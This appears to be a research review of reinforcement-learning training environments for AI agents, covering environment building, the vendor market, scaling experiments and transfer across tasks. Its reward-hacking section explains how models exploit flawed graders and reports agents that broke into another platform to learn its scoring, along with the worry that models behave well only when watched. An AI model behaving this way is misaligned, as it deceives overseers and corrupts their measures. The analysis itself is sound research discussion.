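The environments were first used for imitation. GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, the graders kept 21,009 successful attempts, and a much smaller model with 9 billion parameters learned to copy them. Its average success rate over 14 sets of test tasks rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. This shows that a model can learn a lot from generated environments, although most of the test tasks came from the applications it had trained in. On WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real public websites, its score rose only from 66.5% to 71.5%. Labs also buy environments for imitation, especially labs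 that find large-scale reinforcement learning difficult to run.

Pandya and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning in five of the applications, using 353 different tasks. The score on 125 new tasks in the same applications rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, the equivalent of about a dozen more successes. The gain is encouraging but small, and the experiment did not test whether the model would do better in an unfamiliar application.

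The repairs may be the most informative part of the project. On EchoStay, agents could not operate the control for the number of guests, so their bookings kept the default number without warning. Agents could complete 48% of the affected bookings before the control was fixed and 78% afterwards. In a discussion forum, successes on one group of 37 tasks rose from 0 to 36 after the pages were repaired and made to load faster. In a chat application, the graders no longer matched the data, and only 34% of the tasks could be graded until the agents corrected the mismatch. A developer who used these environments without the repairs would have trained a model on tasks that it could not pass.

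After two rounds of repairs to the EchoStay environment, a model trained in it scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%. But the repairs also changed which tasks the test could include, so part of the increase may come from a fairer test.

Pandya and colleagues also compared detailed environments with simple ones, building both kinds for two real websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI platform Hugging Face. The simple environments had short, separate tasks, while in the detailed ones an early action affected what the model could do later. The researchers then tested the trained models on the real sites.

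| Training | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 80% | 48% |
| Simple environments | 75% | 48% |
| Detailed environments | 85% | 65% |

Pandya and colleagues take this as evidence that training in simple environments can be worse than no training. That evidence is weak, because each site had only a few dozen test tasks and the drop on Allrecipes was about two tasks. The gain on Hugging Face, about 6 tasks out of 37, is more convincing. The amounts of training data were similar but not identical.

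More practice in the same environments also had limits. When recorded attempts increased from 6,400 to 20,000, the WebVoyager score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6% when the model ran without a service that gets round websites' blocks on automated traffic. Adding environments kept raising the score. This supports the case for breadth, but only up to twelve environments.

Echoverse makes it much more plausible that companies can build environments without an engineer spending a week on every task. It is less clear whether they can make those environments varied enough. All twelve Echoverse environments run in a browser, and the same agents built the applications with the same kind of server and database. A thousand more environments built this way might cover many new subjects but repeat the same ways of working.

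### The market for environments

Labs buy many of their environments from start-ups. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would pay for 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Anthropic may have spent more or less than the amount discussed.

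By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three main customers. They believed Anthropic was working with more than a dozen vendors, probably to keep prices down through competition. OpenAI used fewer vendors but spent more on data overall. It had bought hundreds of website replicas to train ChatGPT Agent, and at $20,000 each these would have cost at least several million dollars. It was also building its own team to avoid paying the vendors' margins.

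Demand was strongest for coding, though spending on areas such as music, photography and design had started to grow. Some software companies help labs build environments around their products, while others make it harder. Google, for example, has tightened its limits on automated data collection from products such as Gmail, and vendors would need that data to make good copies.

Larger companies then began to buy the start-ups. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reported one such purchase in July. Mercor supplies labs with experts who write and grade tasks, and Deeptune was one of the start-ups building simulations of workplace software, so the purchase brought both kinds of work into one company.

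In August 2026 The Next Web, citing Business Insider, reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize over an arrangement worth more than $1.5 billion. Google would hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 employees and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, while Mechanize would remain independent. The figure came from four people familiar with the talks, and both companies declined to comment. It covered the whole arrangement, possibly including salaries and licence fees, so it was not a valuation of Mechanize, which investors had valued at $500 million earlier in the year.

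Business Insider reported in September that the hiring was complete, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, according to his LinkedIn profile, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved too. Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive. Sina gives the $1.5 billion only as the amount discussed in the earlier talks, so it is not a confirmed price.

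If Google paid anything close to that, people who can build good tasks are much scarcer than the price of a single task suggests. This fits what Barber and Denain heard about quality control. The deal may also make other labs reluctant to buy from Mechanize. Kourabi and Patel note that after Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, once one of the largest data suppliers, several labs mostly stopped using it because they did not want Meta to learn what data they needed.

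### Reward hacking

The interviewees consistently told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment. Small flaws in a grader matter because the model gets many chances to find them during training. If a model has a 1-in-200 chance of finding a loophole on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in Mechanize's 320 rollouts is 1 − 0.995³²⁰, or about 80%.

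Training then reinforces what the model found. If a task is too hard for the model, 63 of 64 rollouts might fail honestly while the other passes by cheating. The GRPO formula then gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +7.94 and each honest failure −0.13, so the update pushes the model strongly towards the cheat. The task's pass rate of 1.6% is also close to the 2 or 3% that builders look for in a hard but useful task, so they cannot detect the problem from the pass rate alone.

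More graders mean more loopholes, even if the share of bad tasks stays the same. If 1% of graders had a loophole, a set of 1,000 tasks would contain about 10 and the 11 million tasks in the cost illustration would contain about 110,000. People can inspect only a small part of a collection that large. Automatic generation can also copy one mistake into thousands of tasks, but when those tasks share code, a single repair can fix them all, as happened with EchoStay's guest control.

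Checking the database prevents some kinds of cheating, but it shows little about whether the model is working sensibly along the way. Pandya and colleagues therefore added a reward for each useful step during reinforcement learning, with a judge model assessing the steps from screenshots. Because the model being trained could exploit these rewards, they removed the reward for the last step if the final result was wrong, penalised the model for stopping with a wrong result, and told the judge to ignore the model's own description of its actions. They also left the step rewards out of the test scores, so that high marks from the judge could not raise the reported result.

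A deeper worry is that seeking a high score may be the skill that transfers best. Each environment requires different knowledge, but all have graders, so a habit of working out what the grader rewards could raise scores in all of them. Forbes Australia reported a related warning in November 2026 from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. He said that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. In August, METR had investigated OpenAI agents that broke into another company's platform during a test, and found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. Neither case shows that training in more environments causes this behaviour. Developers treat it largely as a quality problem, repeatedly testing graders and repairing the loopholes they find. Barber and Denain report that models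 had become better at not reward hacking over the previous year. This is a reasonable answer for cheating that developers can detect, but it is less reassuring about a model that has learned to behave well only where it expects a grader to catch misbehaviour.

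## Experiments that increase the number of environments

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested the strong claim that variety produces general skill by training copies of one model in different numbers of environments. Most found that variety helps, but the gains were often small, and many of the tests described as "unseen" were more similar to the training environments than that term implies.

Researchers tested the effect of adding environments on game-playing agents before they tested it on language models. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2020) introduced Procgen, OpenAI's set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. Agents trained on a small number of levels did badly on new ones, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In 2021, DeepMind built XLand, a simulated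 3D world in which both the map and the goal of the game vary. After playing about 700,000 different games, its agents could make progress in new ones, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Both projects encouraged training on varied environments, but each Procgen agent learned only one game, and every XLand game had the same physics and the same few actions.

### From one environment to 256

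*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test on language models. It uses 400 environments written by hand, each of which generates unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an antiderivative. These environments are much simpler than a simulated booking site, because the model only reads a problem and writes an answer. The model cannot run code, but the grader can use it to check answers. For an antiderivative, for example, the grader differentiates the answer and compares the result with the original function.

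The difficulty of each environment adapts to the model. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at level 0, and the next level opens once the model gets at least 90% of its answers right at the current top level, over at least 128 attempts. Problems come only from the four highest open levels, so the easiest ones drop out. The model progresses at a different pace in each environment, and after 400 training steps with 256 environments, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12. Without this adjustment, a model with only one environment might master it and stop learning, which would make the comparison unfair. Zeng and colleagues saw this happen when they fixed the difficulty at a low range.

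The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and formed four training sets from the rest, each containing the previous one. The smallest had only multiplication. The set of 4 added division, sorting and a number game, the set of 16 added problems such as finding the shortest path through a network, and the largest had 256 environments. Of the four starting models, one was a base model with 7 billion parameters and the other three had 1.5 billion. Two of these smaller models had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

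For all four models, training on each larger set of environments, with the set-up otherwise identical, led to higher accuracy on the 2,500 test problems. Each step used 128 problems, so in 400 steps a model trained on either 51,200 multiplication problems or about 200 problems of each of 256 types. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data cannot explain why the smaller sets did worse.

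This is good evidence that variety helps, with some reservations. The experiment used only one sequence of environment sets, and training on multiplication may be unusually poor preparation for the test. Accuracy was still rising at 256 environments, but a slowdown would be hard to see because the last step multiplied the number of environments by 16, while earlier steps multiplied it by 4.

Judging by their names, the test environments also have similar environments in the training set. CountdownClose, SkyscraperPuzzle and DoubleStackSorting are in the test, while CountdownEqual, SkyscraperSumPuzzle and SingleStackSorting are among the 256 training environments. None of these three training environments is in the set of 16. Part of the improvement from 16 to 256 may therefore come from practice on similar puzzles, as the weak claim predicts. Part may also come from learning other answer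 formats, since a model that practises only multiplication always answers with a single number, while some test puzzles require a list or a grid.

Zeng and colleagues also tested their models on benchmarks written by other people. They took a model whose progress had stalled after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and trained it in all 400 environments. Its average over six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing with its old training data added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours. With a different starting model, training in the 400 environments gave a result about 2 points higher than training on 103,000 mathematics problems. So practice on artificial puzzles carries over to other reasoning tests. But these experiments did not vary the number of environments, so they cannot show how much of the gain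 came from having 400 of them.

### The same number of problems in four environments

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of environments while holding the number of problems fixed. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 problems from a single environment and another copy on 5,000 problems from each of four environments. A larger AI model wrote all the problems.

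The four environments give the model different tasks involving a program. In induction, the model sees examples of inputs and outputs and writes the program. In deduction, it predicts what a given program will output, and in abduction, it finds an input that leads to a given output. In fuzzing, it looks for a valid input that makes the program fail a test. The single-environment copy was trained only on induction, which is the closest of the four to ordinary coding problems.

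The copy trained on four environments did clearly better than the induction-only copy on two mathematics benchmarks, although neither had trained on mathematics. It solved slightly fewer new coding problems with one try at each, but more when one success in ten tries was enough. The induction-only copy also got worse at medium coding problems while improving on easy ones, a fault the four-environment copy avoided.

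Adding more problems of the same kind helped much less. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000, performance still levelled off early. Adding 20,000 generated problems to the 25,000 real ones worked better on most coding measures, even though total training stayed the same, so the model saw each problem less often.

This experiment is small but well controlled, and its mathematics test is quite unlike the training. Its weakness is that using four environments changes the content of the training as well as the number of environments. Predicting a program's output by hand resembles calculation, so deduction problems alone might improve mathematics performance. Only separate runs with each of the other three environments could show whether variety or content caused the improvement.

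### How quickly the gains shrink

Four environments is still far fewer than the thousands that Barnett and colleagues propose. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used more than most studies in *SCALER*. They used a language model to help convert programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments with adjustable difficulty, then trained two base models on nested sets of 8, 64, 512 and 2,739 environments, with the same training budget each time. They averaged the results over five outside benchmarks, three of them in mathematics.

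| Model | Before training | 8 environments | 2,739 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 25.7% | about 34% | 40.2% |
| 4 billion parameters | 35.9% | about 52% | 54.3% |

The larger model gained about 16 points from training in 8 environments and only about 2 more from the other 2,731. Most of the 16-point gain probably has little to do with those particular environments, because many kinds of reinforcement learning can teach a base model to reason through a problem and present an answer. Training on 7,500 ordinary mathematics problems raised the same model's score to 52.0%.

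Going from 8 to 2,739 environments is about 8.4 doublings, so each doubling added about 0.3 points for the larger model and 0.7 for the smaller one. Xu and colleagues say that the gains had not levelled off, which is compatible with these figures, but if each doubling adds the same amount, each new environment adds very little once there are thousands. If the trend continued, going from 2,739 environments to 100,000 would add about 1.4 points for the larger model.

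These environments are puzzles with one written answer, but others have studied environments in which a model operates software. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build 85 such environments, with 842 tools for work such as shopping, travel and finance. They trained models of three sizes in random subsets of 50 and 75 environments and in all 85. The models first imitated recorded solutions and then went through reinforcement learning. Scores on a benchmark of long exchanges with tools rose with each increase in the number of environments, and rose more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85.

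Xu and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns and suggest that the later environments overlap with earlier ones. That may be true, but their data is weak evidence for it. The first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first should have brought 2.5 times the gain of the second even if every environment was equally useful. If every doubling of the number of environments was equally useful, the ratio should have been 3.2. The amount of training data probably changed too. The full set had 2,575 training examples, about 30 per environment, so a subset of 50 environments would have had about 1,500 unless the researchers kept the total the same.

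*Agent World Model* (2026), which describes an automatic pipeline that produced 1,000 tool-use environments for about 57 cents each, found a much larger effect. After training in 10 of the environments, a 4-billion-parameter model did much worse on outside benchmarks than before. Training in 100 brought large gains, and training in 526 brought more. According to the paper, the model trained in 10 environments probably did worse because it had adapted too closely to them.

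Repetition is another possible explanation. A full training run drew 64 tasks at each of up to 96 steps, or about 6,100 draws. The 526 environments contained 3,315 tasks, so the model trained on each task about twice. At the same average number of tasks per environment, ten environments would contain only about 63 tasks, and the model would have trained on each nearly 100 times. Ten environments with several hundred tasks each might have done far less damage.

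The gains from 526 environments were also uneven. The 4-billion-parameter model's overall score on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software tools correctly, rose from 54.9% to 64.5%. On MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers, the percentages correspond to an increase from 11 to 12 successes out of 179. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose by 26.7 points on the BFCL tasks that needed the fewest tool calls, but by only 1.1 points on those that needed the most. Much of the improvement seems to come from learning to call tools in the right form, which is useful but far from general competence.

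*Agent-World* (2026), which builds tool-use environments from material on the web, shows a clearer sign of a plateau. Its average score across four domains roughly doubled as the number of environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then flattened, according to Jiaxin Zhang's survey *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026). Zhang concludes that beyond some point, which tasks a developer adds matters more than how many.

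Developers of large open models have published few experiments of this kind. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model is a partial exception. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments for general tool use and trained a version of the model only on those. That version improved substantially on three outside tool-use benchmarks, while a related model whose reinforcement learning covered only code and search did not. This suggests that the variety of training environments matters in very large models too. But DeepSeek compared different kinds of environment and did not publish scores for different numbers of them, so its result cannot show where the gains level off.

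### When environments interfere with one another

More environments can also make a model worse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 environments in which the model has to look at images, such as mazes, board games and diagrams. They kept 30 for testing and gave each training run a total of 7,680 problems. As the number of environments grew, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell.

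They then compared all 170 training environments with two smaller sets of 30. They chose one set at random across categories and the other with their own procedure. The table gives scores on the 30 test environments, separately for single-step and multi-step tasks.

| Training | 4B model, one step | 4B model, several steps | 8B model, one step | 8B model, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
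| 30 random environments | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 chosen environments | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

Training on nearly six times as many environments did not improve results on one-step tasks. It helped somewhat on longer tasks, but the smaller model still scored lower than it had before training. Training on the 30 chosen environments produced better results than training on all 170 in every column.

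The procedure for choosing them adds one environment at a time. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 break down recorded attempts into the abilities they used, such as identifying a target's position, which gave 72 core abilities across the pool. At each step, the procedure picks the environment with the highest value of

new abilities covered − similarity to environments already chosen − conflict with them.

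Two environments conflict when training in one would push the model's parameters in roughly the opposite direction from training in the other. Conflict mattered most. The full procedure improved the smaller model's test scores by 40% relative to no training, but without the conflict term the improvement was only 3%.

Images seem to be a large part of the problem. The researchers made text versions of a set of environments, with the same rules and goals, and compared a generalist model trained in all of them with specialists that each trained in one. With text, the generalist scored 69.5 and the specialists averaged 70.4. With images, the scores were 43.2 and 48.4. This may be why Zeng and colleagues, who used only text, got steady gains from mixing so many environments.

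A fixed budget also puts a large set at a disadvantage. With 7,680 problems in total, a set of 30 environments gets 256 problems per environment, while a set of 170 gets only 45. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have had enough training. Keeping the total equal is the right way to test whether variety helps by itself, but a company that buys more environments will probably also buy more computing power to train in them. The experiment shows that the number of environments can be a poor guide to what a model will learn from them, but it does not show that 170 environments would do worse than 30 with a larger budget.

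In comparisons between projects, too, those with more environments did not score higher. In Xu and colleagues' tests of 4-billion-parameter models, models trained on their 85 environments averaged 30.8% across four benchmarks. Models trained on a rival project's 191 environments averaged 29.6%, and those trained on the 526 environments from *Agent World Model* averaged 25.5%. The projects also used different training methods, so the smaller number of environments may not explain the better score.

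### Tests from the same generator

Most of these experiments support the strong claim only if the tests are really unlike the training environments. But held-out environments often come from the same generator as the training environments, whether that is a program, a pipeline of AI agents, or a team of people with their own habits.

A held-out environment from the same generator as the training environments measures a model's average score on everything that generator could produce, but the strong claim is about its average score on real work. Training in more of the generator's environments gives the model a better sample of what the generator makes, so the first score will usually rise. It can rise even if the score on real work stays the same, because the test shares features with the training environments, such as their answer formats and the way they phrase instructions.

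*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching through fictional worlds, then tests them on newly generated worlds, including one ten times larger than the training world. The models did well even though no fact in the test appeared in training, and the paper concludes that they had acquired a generalizable search skill. The test rules out memorized facts as the explanation. But the new worlds come from the same generator as the training world, so the result does not show whether the models could search a badly organized company archive, where documents contradict one another and some are missing.

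Zhang and colleagues distinguish between new tasks and new rules, which gives another reason for caution. Every RLVE environment has the same rules in their sense, because the model always reads a problem and writes one answer. They would probably count the 256 environments as 256 kinds of task in a single environment. If so, the experiment does not test the ability to work out unfamiliar rules, which is the basis of their case for general skill.

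Models can improve much more on generated tests than on other tests. Jiaxin Zhang describes Endless Terminals, a project in which models improved a lot on generated command-line tasks but only a little on a human-written benchmark unless they had first learned from worked examples.

An outside benchmark is a better test, but researchers can still make it more like the training environments. *Agent World Model* converted its benchmarks so that the model used one standard command to list the tools and another to call them, the same kind of interface as in training. With this interface, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 12 points on BFCL. When Xu and colleagues tested the published model in their own set-up, it gained about half a point on single exchanges and one point on longer ones, and its average over four benchmarks was slightly below that of the model it started from. Their figures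 aren't necessarily fairer, because they were testing a competitor and scored the benchmark somewhat differently. Even so, a general skill should not depend so heavily on how the tools are connected.

Training tasks may also resemble the benchmark. Some pipelines start from existing collections of tasks, and Jiaxin Zhang notes that researchers rarely measure how much the generated tasks overlap in meaning with the tests. A stricter experiment would train on environments from several independent generators and reserve all environments from another generator for testing.

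### The weak and strong claims

The weak claim fits nearly all of these results. Models improve at what they practise, and a larger set of environments is more likely to include something close to the test. Zhu and colleagues add that correcting one weakness can damage another skill when the budget is fixed and the environments conflict.

The strong claim also has some support. Sancaktar and colleagues' model improved at mathematics after practising four kinds of coding problem, and RLVE's puzzles raised scores on benchmarks they were not modelled on. Neither result would be likely if environments taught only the skills they contain. Variety also helped when the amount of training stayed the same, so the gains do not come only from longer training.

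But none of these curves shows a point where a developer could stop building environments for each new skill. SCALER's results look more like the opposite, with a large gain from the first few environments and a small, steady gain from each doubling after that. The successful outside tests are also mostly short problems with definite answers, which differ somewhat from the training puzzles but differ much more from a month of office work.

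The best defence of the strong claim is that most of these models were too small. They generally had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and their training runs were tiny by the standards of a large lab. A change like the one GPT-3 brought could appear in reinforcement learning at a scale that academic groups cannot afford. That possibility is a reason to run the experiment on a much larger model, but it is not evidence that the experiment would succeed.

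## How far training gains carry to unlike tasks

Whether a developer can ever stop building environments depends on how different a new task can be before the gains from training disappear. A model that has practised booking flats on a simulated rental site might later meet a task at any of four distances from that practice:

1. a harder version of the same task, such as a booking with six conditions instead of two
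2. a new environment of the same kind, such as an airline's website
3. a different domain, such as a question about contract law
4. a task with no automatic grader, such as planning a holiday that a particular family will enjoy.

If gains carry to harder versions of the training tasks, developers can leave some tasks out of training, and if gains carry to new environments, they can leave out whole applications. The strong claim also requires gains to carry to other domains. Transfer to tasks without a grader matters because developers cannot cover those tasks by building more automatically graded environments.

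### Harder versions and new environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured transfer over the two shortest distances, using the same models for both. They used five text environments in which a model acts over several turns. In WebShop the model buys products from a simulated shop, in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, in TextCraft it crafts items as in the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does simulated household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. They trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

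They sorted each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. The table shows that model's scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
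| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In three of the five environments, training on easy tasks produced more than 90% of the gain from training on hard tasks. The lowest share was 64%, in SearchQA. This is strong transfer, but "hard" here only means that the untrained model usually failed, and some of those failures probably came from unfamiliarity with the environment. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command. A model that learns the commands from easy chores can then complete many of the hard ones.

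Gains carried much less well to new environments. Xi and colleagues trained the model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
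| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points. Fifteen of the larger model's 20 results in unfamiliar environments were improvements, but more than 60% of the total gain came from BabyAI, where the model already did well before training. Training in other environments left the average SearchQA score unchanged and slightly lowered the average ALFWorld score.

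The worst result was the fall from 28.6 to 10.3 on WebShop after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to the model relying on that list and performing poorly without one. That is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

These environments differ in their commands and feedback as well as their goals, so they come closer than RLVE's written puzzles to testing the unfamiliar rules that Zhang and colleagues care about. The gains in these environments are small.

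Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other, in all 20 possible orders. Their results average to a gain of 3.8 points in the three environments the model had not seen, compared with 3.4 points after training in only one. The second environment added almost nothing to general skill, though two is a very small number of environments. The order also mattered. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA raised the TextCraft score to 40.6, while the reverse order lowered it to 25.0.

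Training in sequence worked much better for accumulating specific skills. After training in a second environment, the model scored an average of only 2 points lower in the first. When the researchers trained it in all five environments in turn, it did about as well as a model trained on a random mixture of them. This supports the weak claim, because a developer can add environments as it builds them without losing most of what the model learned earlier.

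### Existing models in *Breaking Barriers*

The best-known evidence against transfer to other domains comes from *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). They began with models that others had already trained. They found 31 on Hugging Face that had gone through reinforcement learning and kept those whose developers had disclosed the training data. Adding other sizes of the same models brought the total to 18.

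Researchers compared each trained model with the model it started from on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

These averages should be read with caution because individual results vary widely. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domain they were trained on. Outside that domain, three very large losses account for the entire average decline, and the other 15 models gained 1.3 points on average. But the medians, which are less sensitive to extremes, also show a gain inside the training domain (1.7 points) and a loss outside it (2.5 points).

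Some of the extreme scores probably have little to do with reasoning. One model fell from 64% to 7% on TabFact, a benchmark of true-or-false statements about tables. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably giving answers that the grader could not parse. The same problem can inflate gains. A coding model solved 0.5% of the easy problems in the MBPP benchmark before reinforcement learning and 77% after.

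Researchers who compare finished models also attribute to reinforcement learning the effects of everything else the developers did. Hu and colleagues list instruction-following as the only reinforcement-learning domain for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, yet its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 3% to 56%. Nvidia had very likely trained it on mathematics at another stage.

Training gains carried over between mathematics and programming but not to knowledge-intensive reasoning. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming, and those trained only on programming gained 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. Models trained on either or both lost an average of 0.3 points in knowledge-intensive reasoning.

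### Training on one domain at a time

Because the existing models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They made three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained each on 40,000 problems from a single domain, using the same procedure. None made a statistically significant gain across the domains it had not trained on. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points across the other domains, although its programming score improved.

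In a run on mathematics, longer training widened the gap between mathematics and other tasks. The gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 points after 100 steps to 4.7 after 1,200, while the loss on other tasks grew from 0.3 to 1.5.

The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions scored lower than before on the benchmarks from its own domain, even though its average reward rose by 71% during training. Most of the drop came from FinBench, a financial benchmark, where its accuracy fell from 52% to 41%. The other two copies also lost the most there. On the remaining knowledge benchmarks, all three copies' scores rose or fell by less than 5 points. These results support the finding that gains can vanish, but they are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning damages knowledge-intensive reasoning in general.

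Hu and colleagues think gains carry over when two domains require similar patterns of reasoning. To test this, they had one AI model solve 1,470 benchmark problems and another label each step of its reasoning as, for example, planning, carrying out a calculation or checking. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using the Jeffreys divergence,

*J*(*P*, *Q*) = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ),

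where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of step type *i* in the two domains. The result is zero if the mixes are identical. It was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive reasoning, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge-intensive reasoning. Two benchmarks from within the knowledge domain differed by 0.19 on average, slightly more than mathematics differs from programming. So "knowledge-intensive reasoning" may not be one domain in any useful sense, and training on one part of it need not help with another.

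The explanation fits the results, but the measure is crude. It counts how often planning or checking steps appear in a solution, so two problems can have the same mix of steps and require completely different knowledge.

Hu and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on an equal mixture of the three domains, again with about 40,000 problems. It gained 1.9 points in programming but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 in knowledge-intensive reasoning. Variety did not make this model more general, but advocates of more environments have in mind a much more carefully chosen variety than three domains in equal parts.

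### Evidence for wider transfer

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains across domains. Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs that generate and grade problems in areas such as algebra, logic and games. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one category at a time and tested it on others.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
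|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC (visual patterns as text) | 6.5% | 4.2% |

The gain from games to algebra is striking because the model learned so little about games. In a separate test, a model trained on several games scored 3.3% on a game it had not practised. The improvement in algebra therefore probably did not come from skill at games. It may have come from a more general habit, such as working through a problem in order, keeping track of constraints or presenting the answer properly. Stojanovski and colleagues gave a small reward for correct formatting during training and attribute part of the early rise in reward to it. They scored the tests only on accuracy, but better formatting can still raise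 that score if the grader fails to recognise correct answers that are badly formatted.

Results on outside benchmarks were mixed. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematics problems, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark, while a Llama model of the same size gained 1.1. Both gained only 0.5 points on GSM8K, which is easier. The training may have brought out mathematical ability that Qwen already had.

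*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tests transfer in a setting where formatting is less likely to explain the gains. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, without any problems or answer formats from the four test benchmarks. It improved on all four, and the gains came from reinforcement learning, not from the earlier stage in which it imitated examples. All four benchmarks were in mathematics, so this is transfer within a domain.

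In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, published in July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang tested transfer between more distant domains. Zhu and Kang had also worked on *Breaking Barriers*. The team trained separate versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and SQL, a language for querying databases, then tested each version on the other three domains. Scores improved over the starting model in nine of the 12 pairs of training and test domains. Training on mathematics raised scores in all three other domains, including a gain of 25.9 points in general knowledge. Training on SQL lowered the mathematics score by 4.0 points.

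These figures are not ordinary accuracies. A generalization bound is a guaranteed minimum, meaning that the model's true average accuracy on such problems is at least this high with, in this case, 95% probability. For a domain the model did not train on, the formula is

bound = measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√*n*) × √(ln(2/0.05) ÷ 2*m*),

where *m* is the number of test problems and *n* is the number of attempts at each. With 4,096 problems and 64 attempts, the deduction is about 2.4 points. If the starting model's figure is a plain accuracy, as in the paper's main comparison, SQL training really lowered mathematics by about 1.6 points, and the transfer elsewhere was slightly better than the bounds suggest.

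The method Zhu and colleagues used to obtain useful bounds may also have affected transfer. They first trained a model in the usual way, then taught a second copy to imitate it while changing only 3,984 numbers, each limited to one of five values. The update for mathematics takes less than a kilobyte. A change this small can probably alter how a model approaches a problem more easily than it can store specialised knowledge, and it may damage other skills less than ordinary training would.

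### Tasks without an automatic grader

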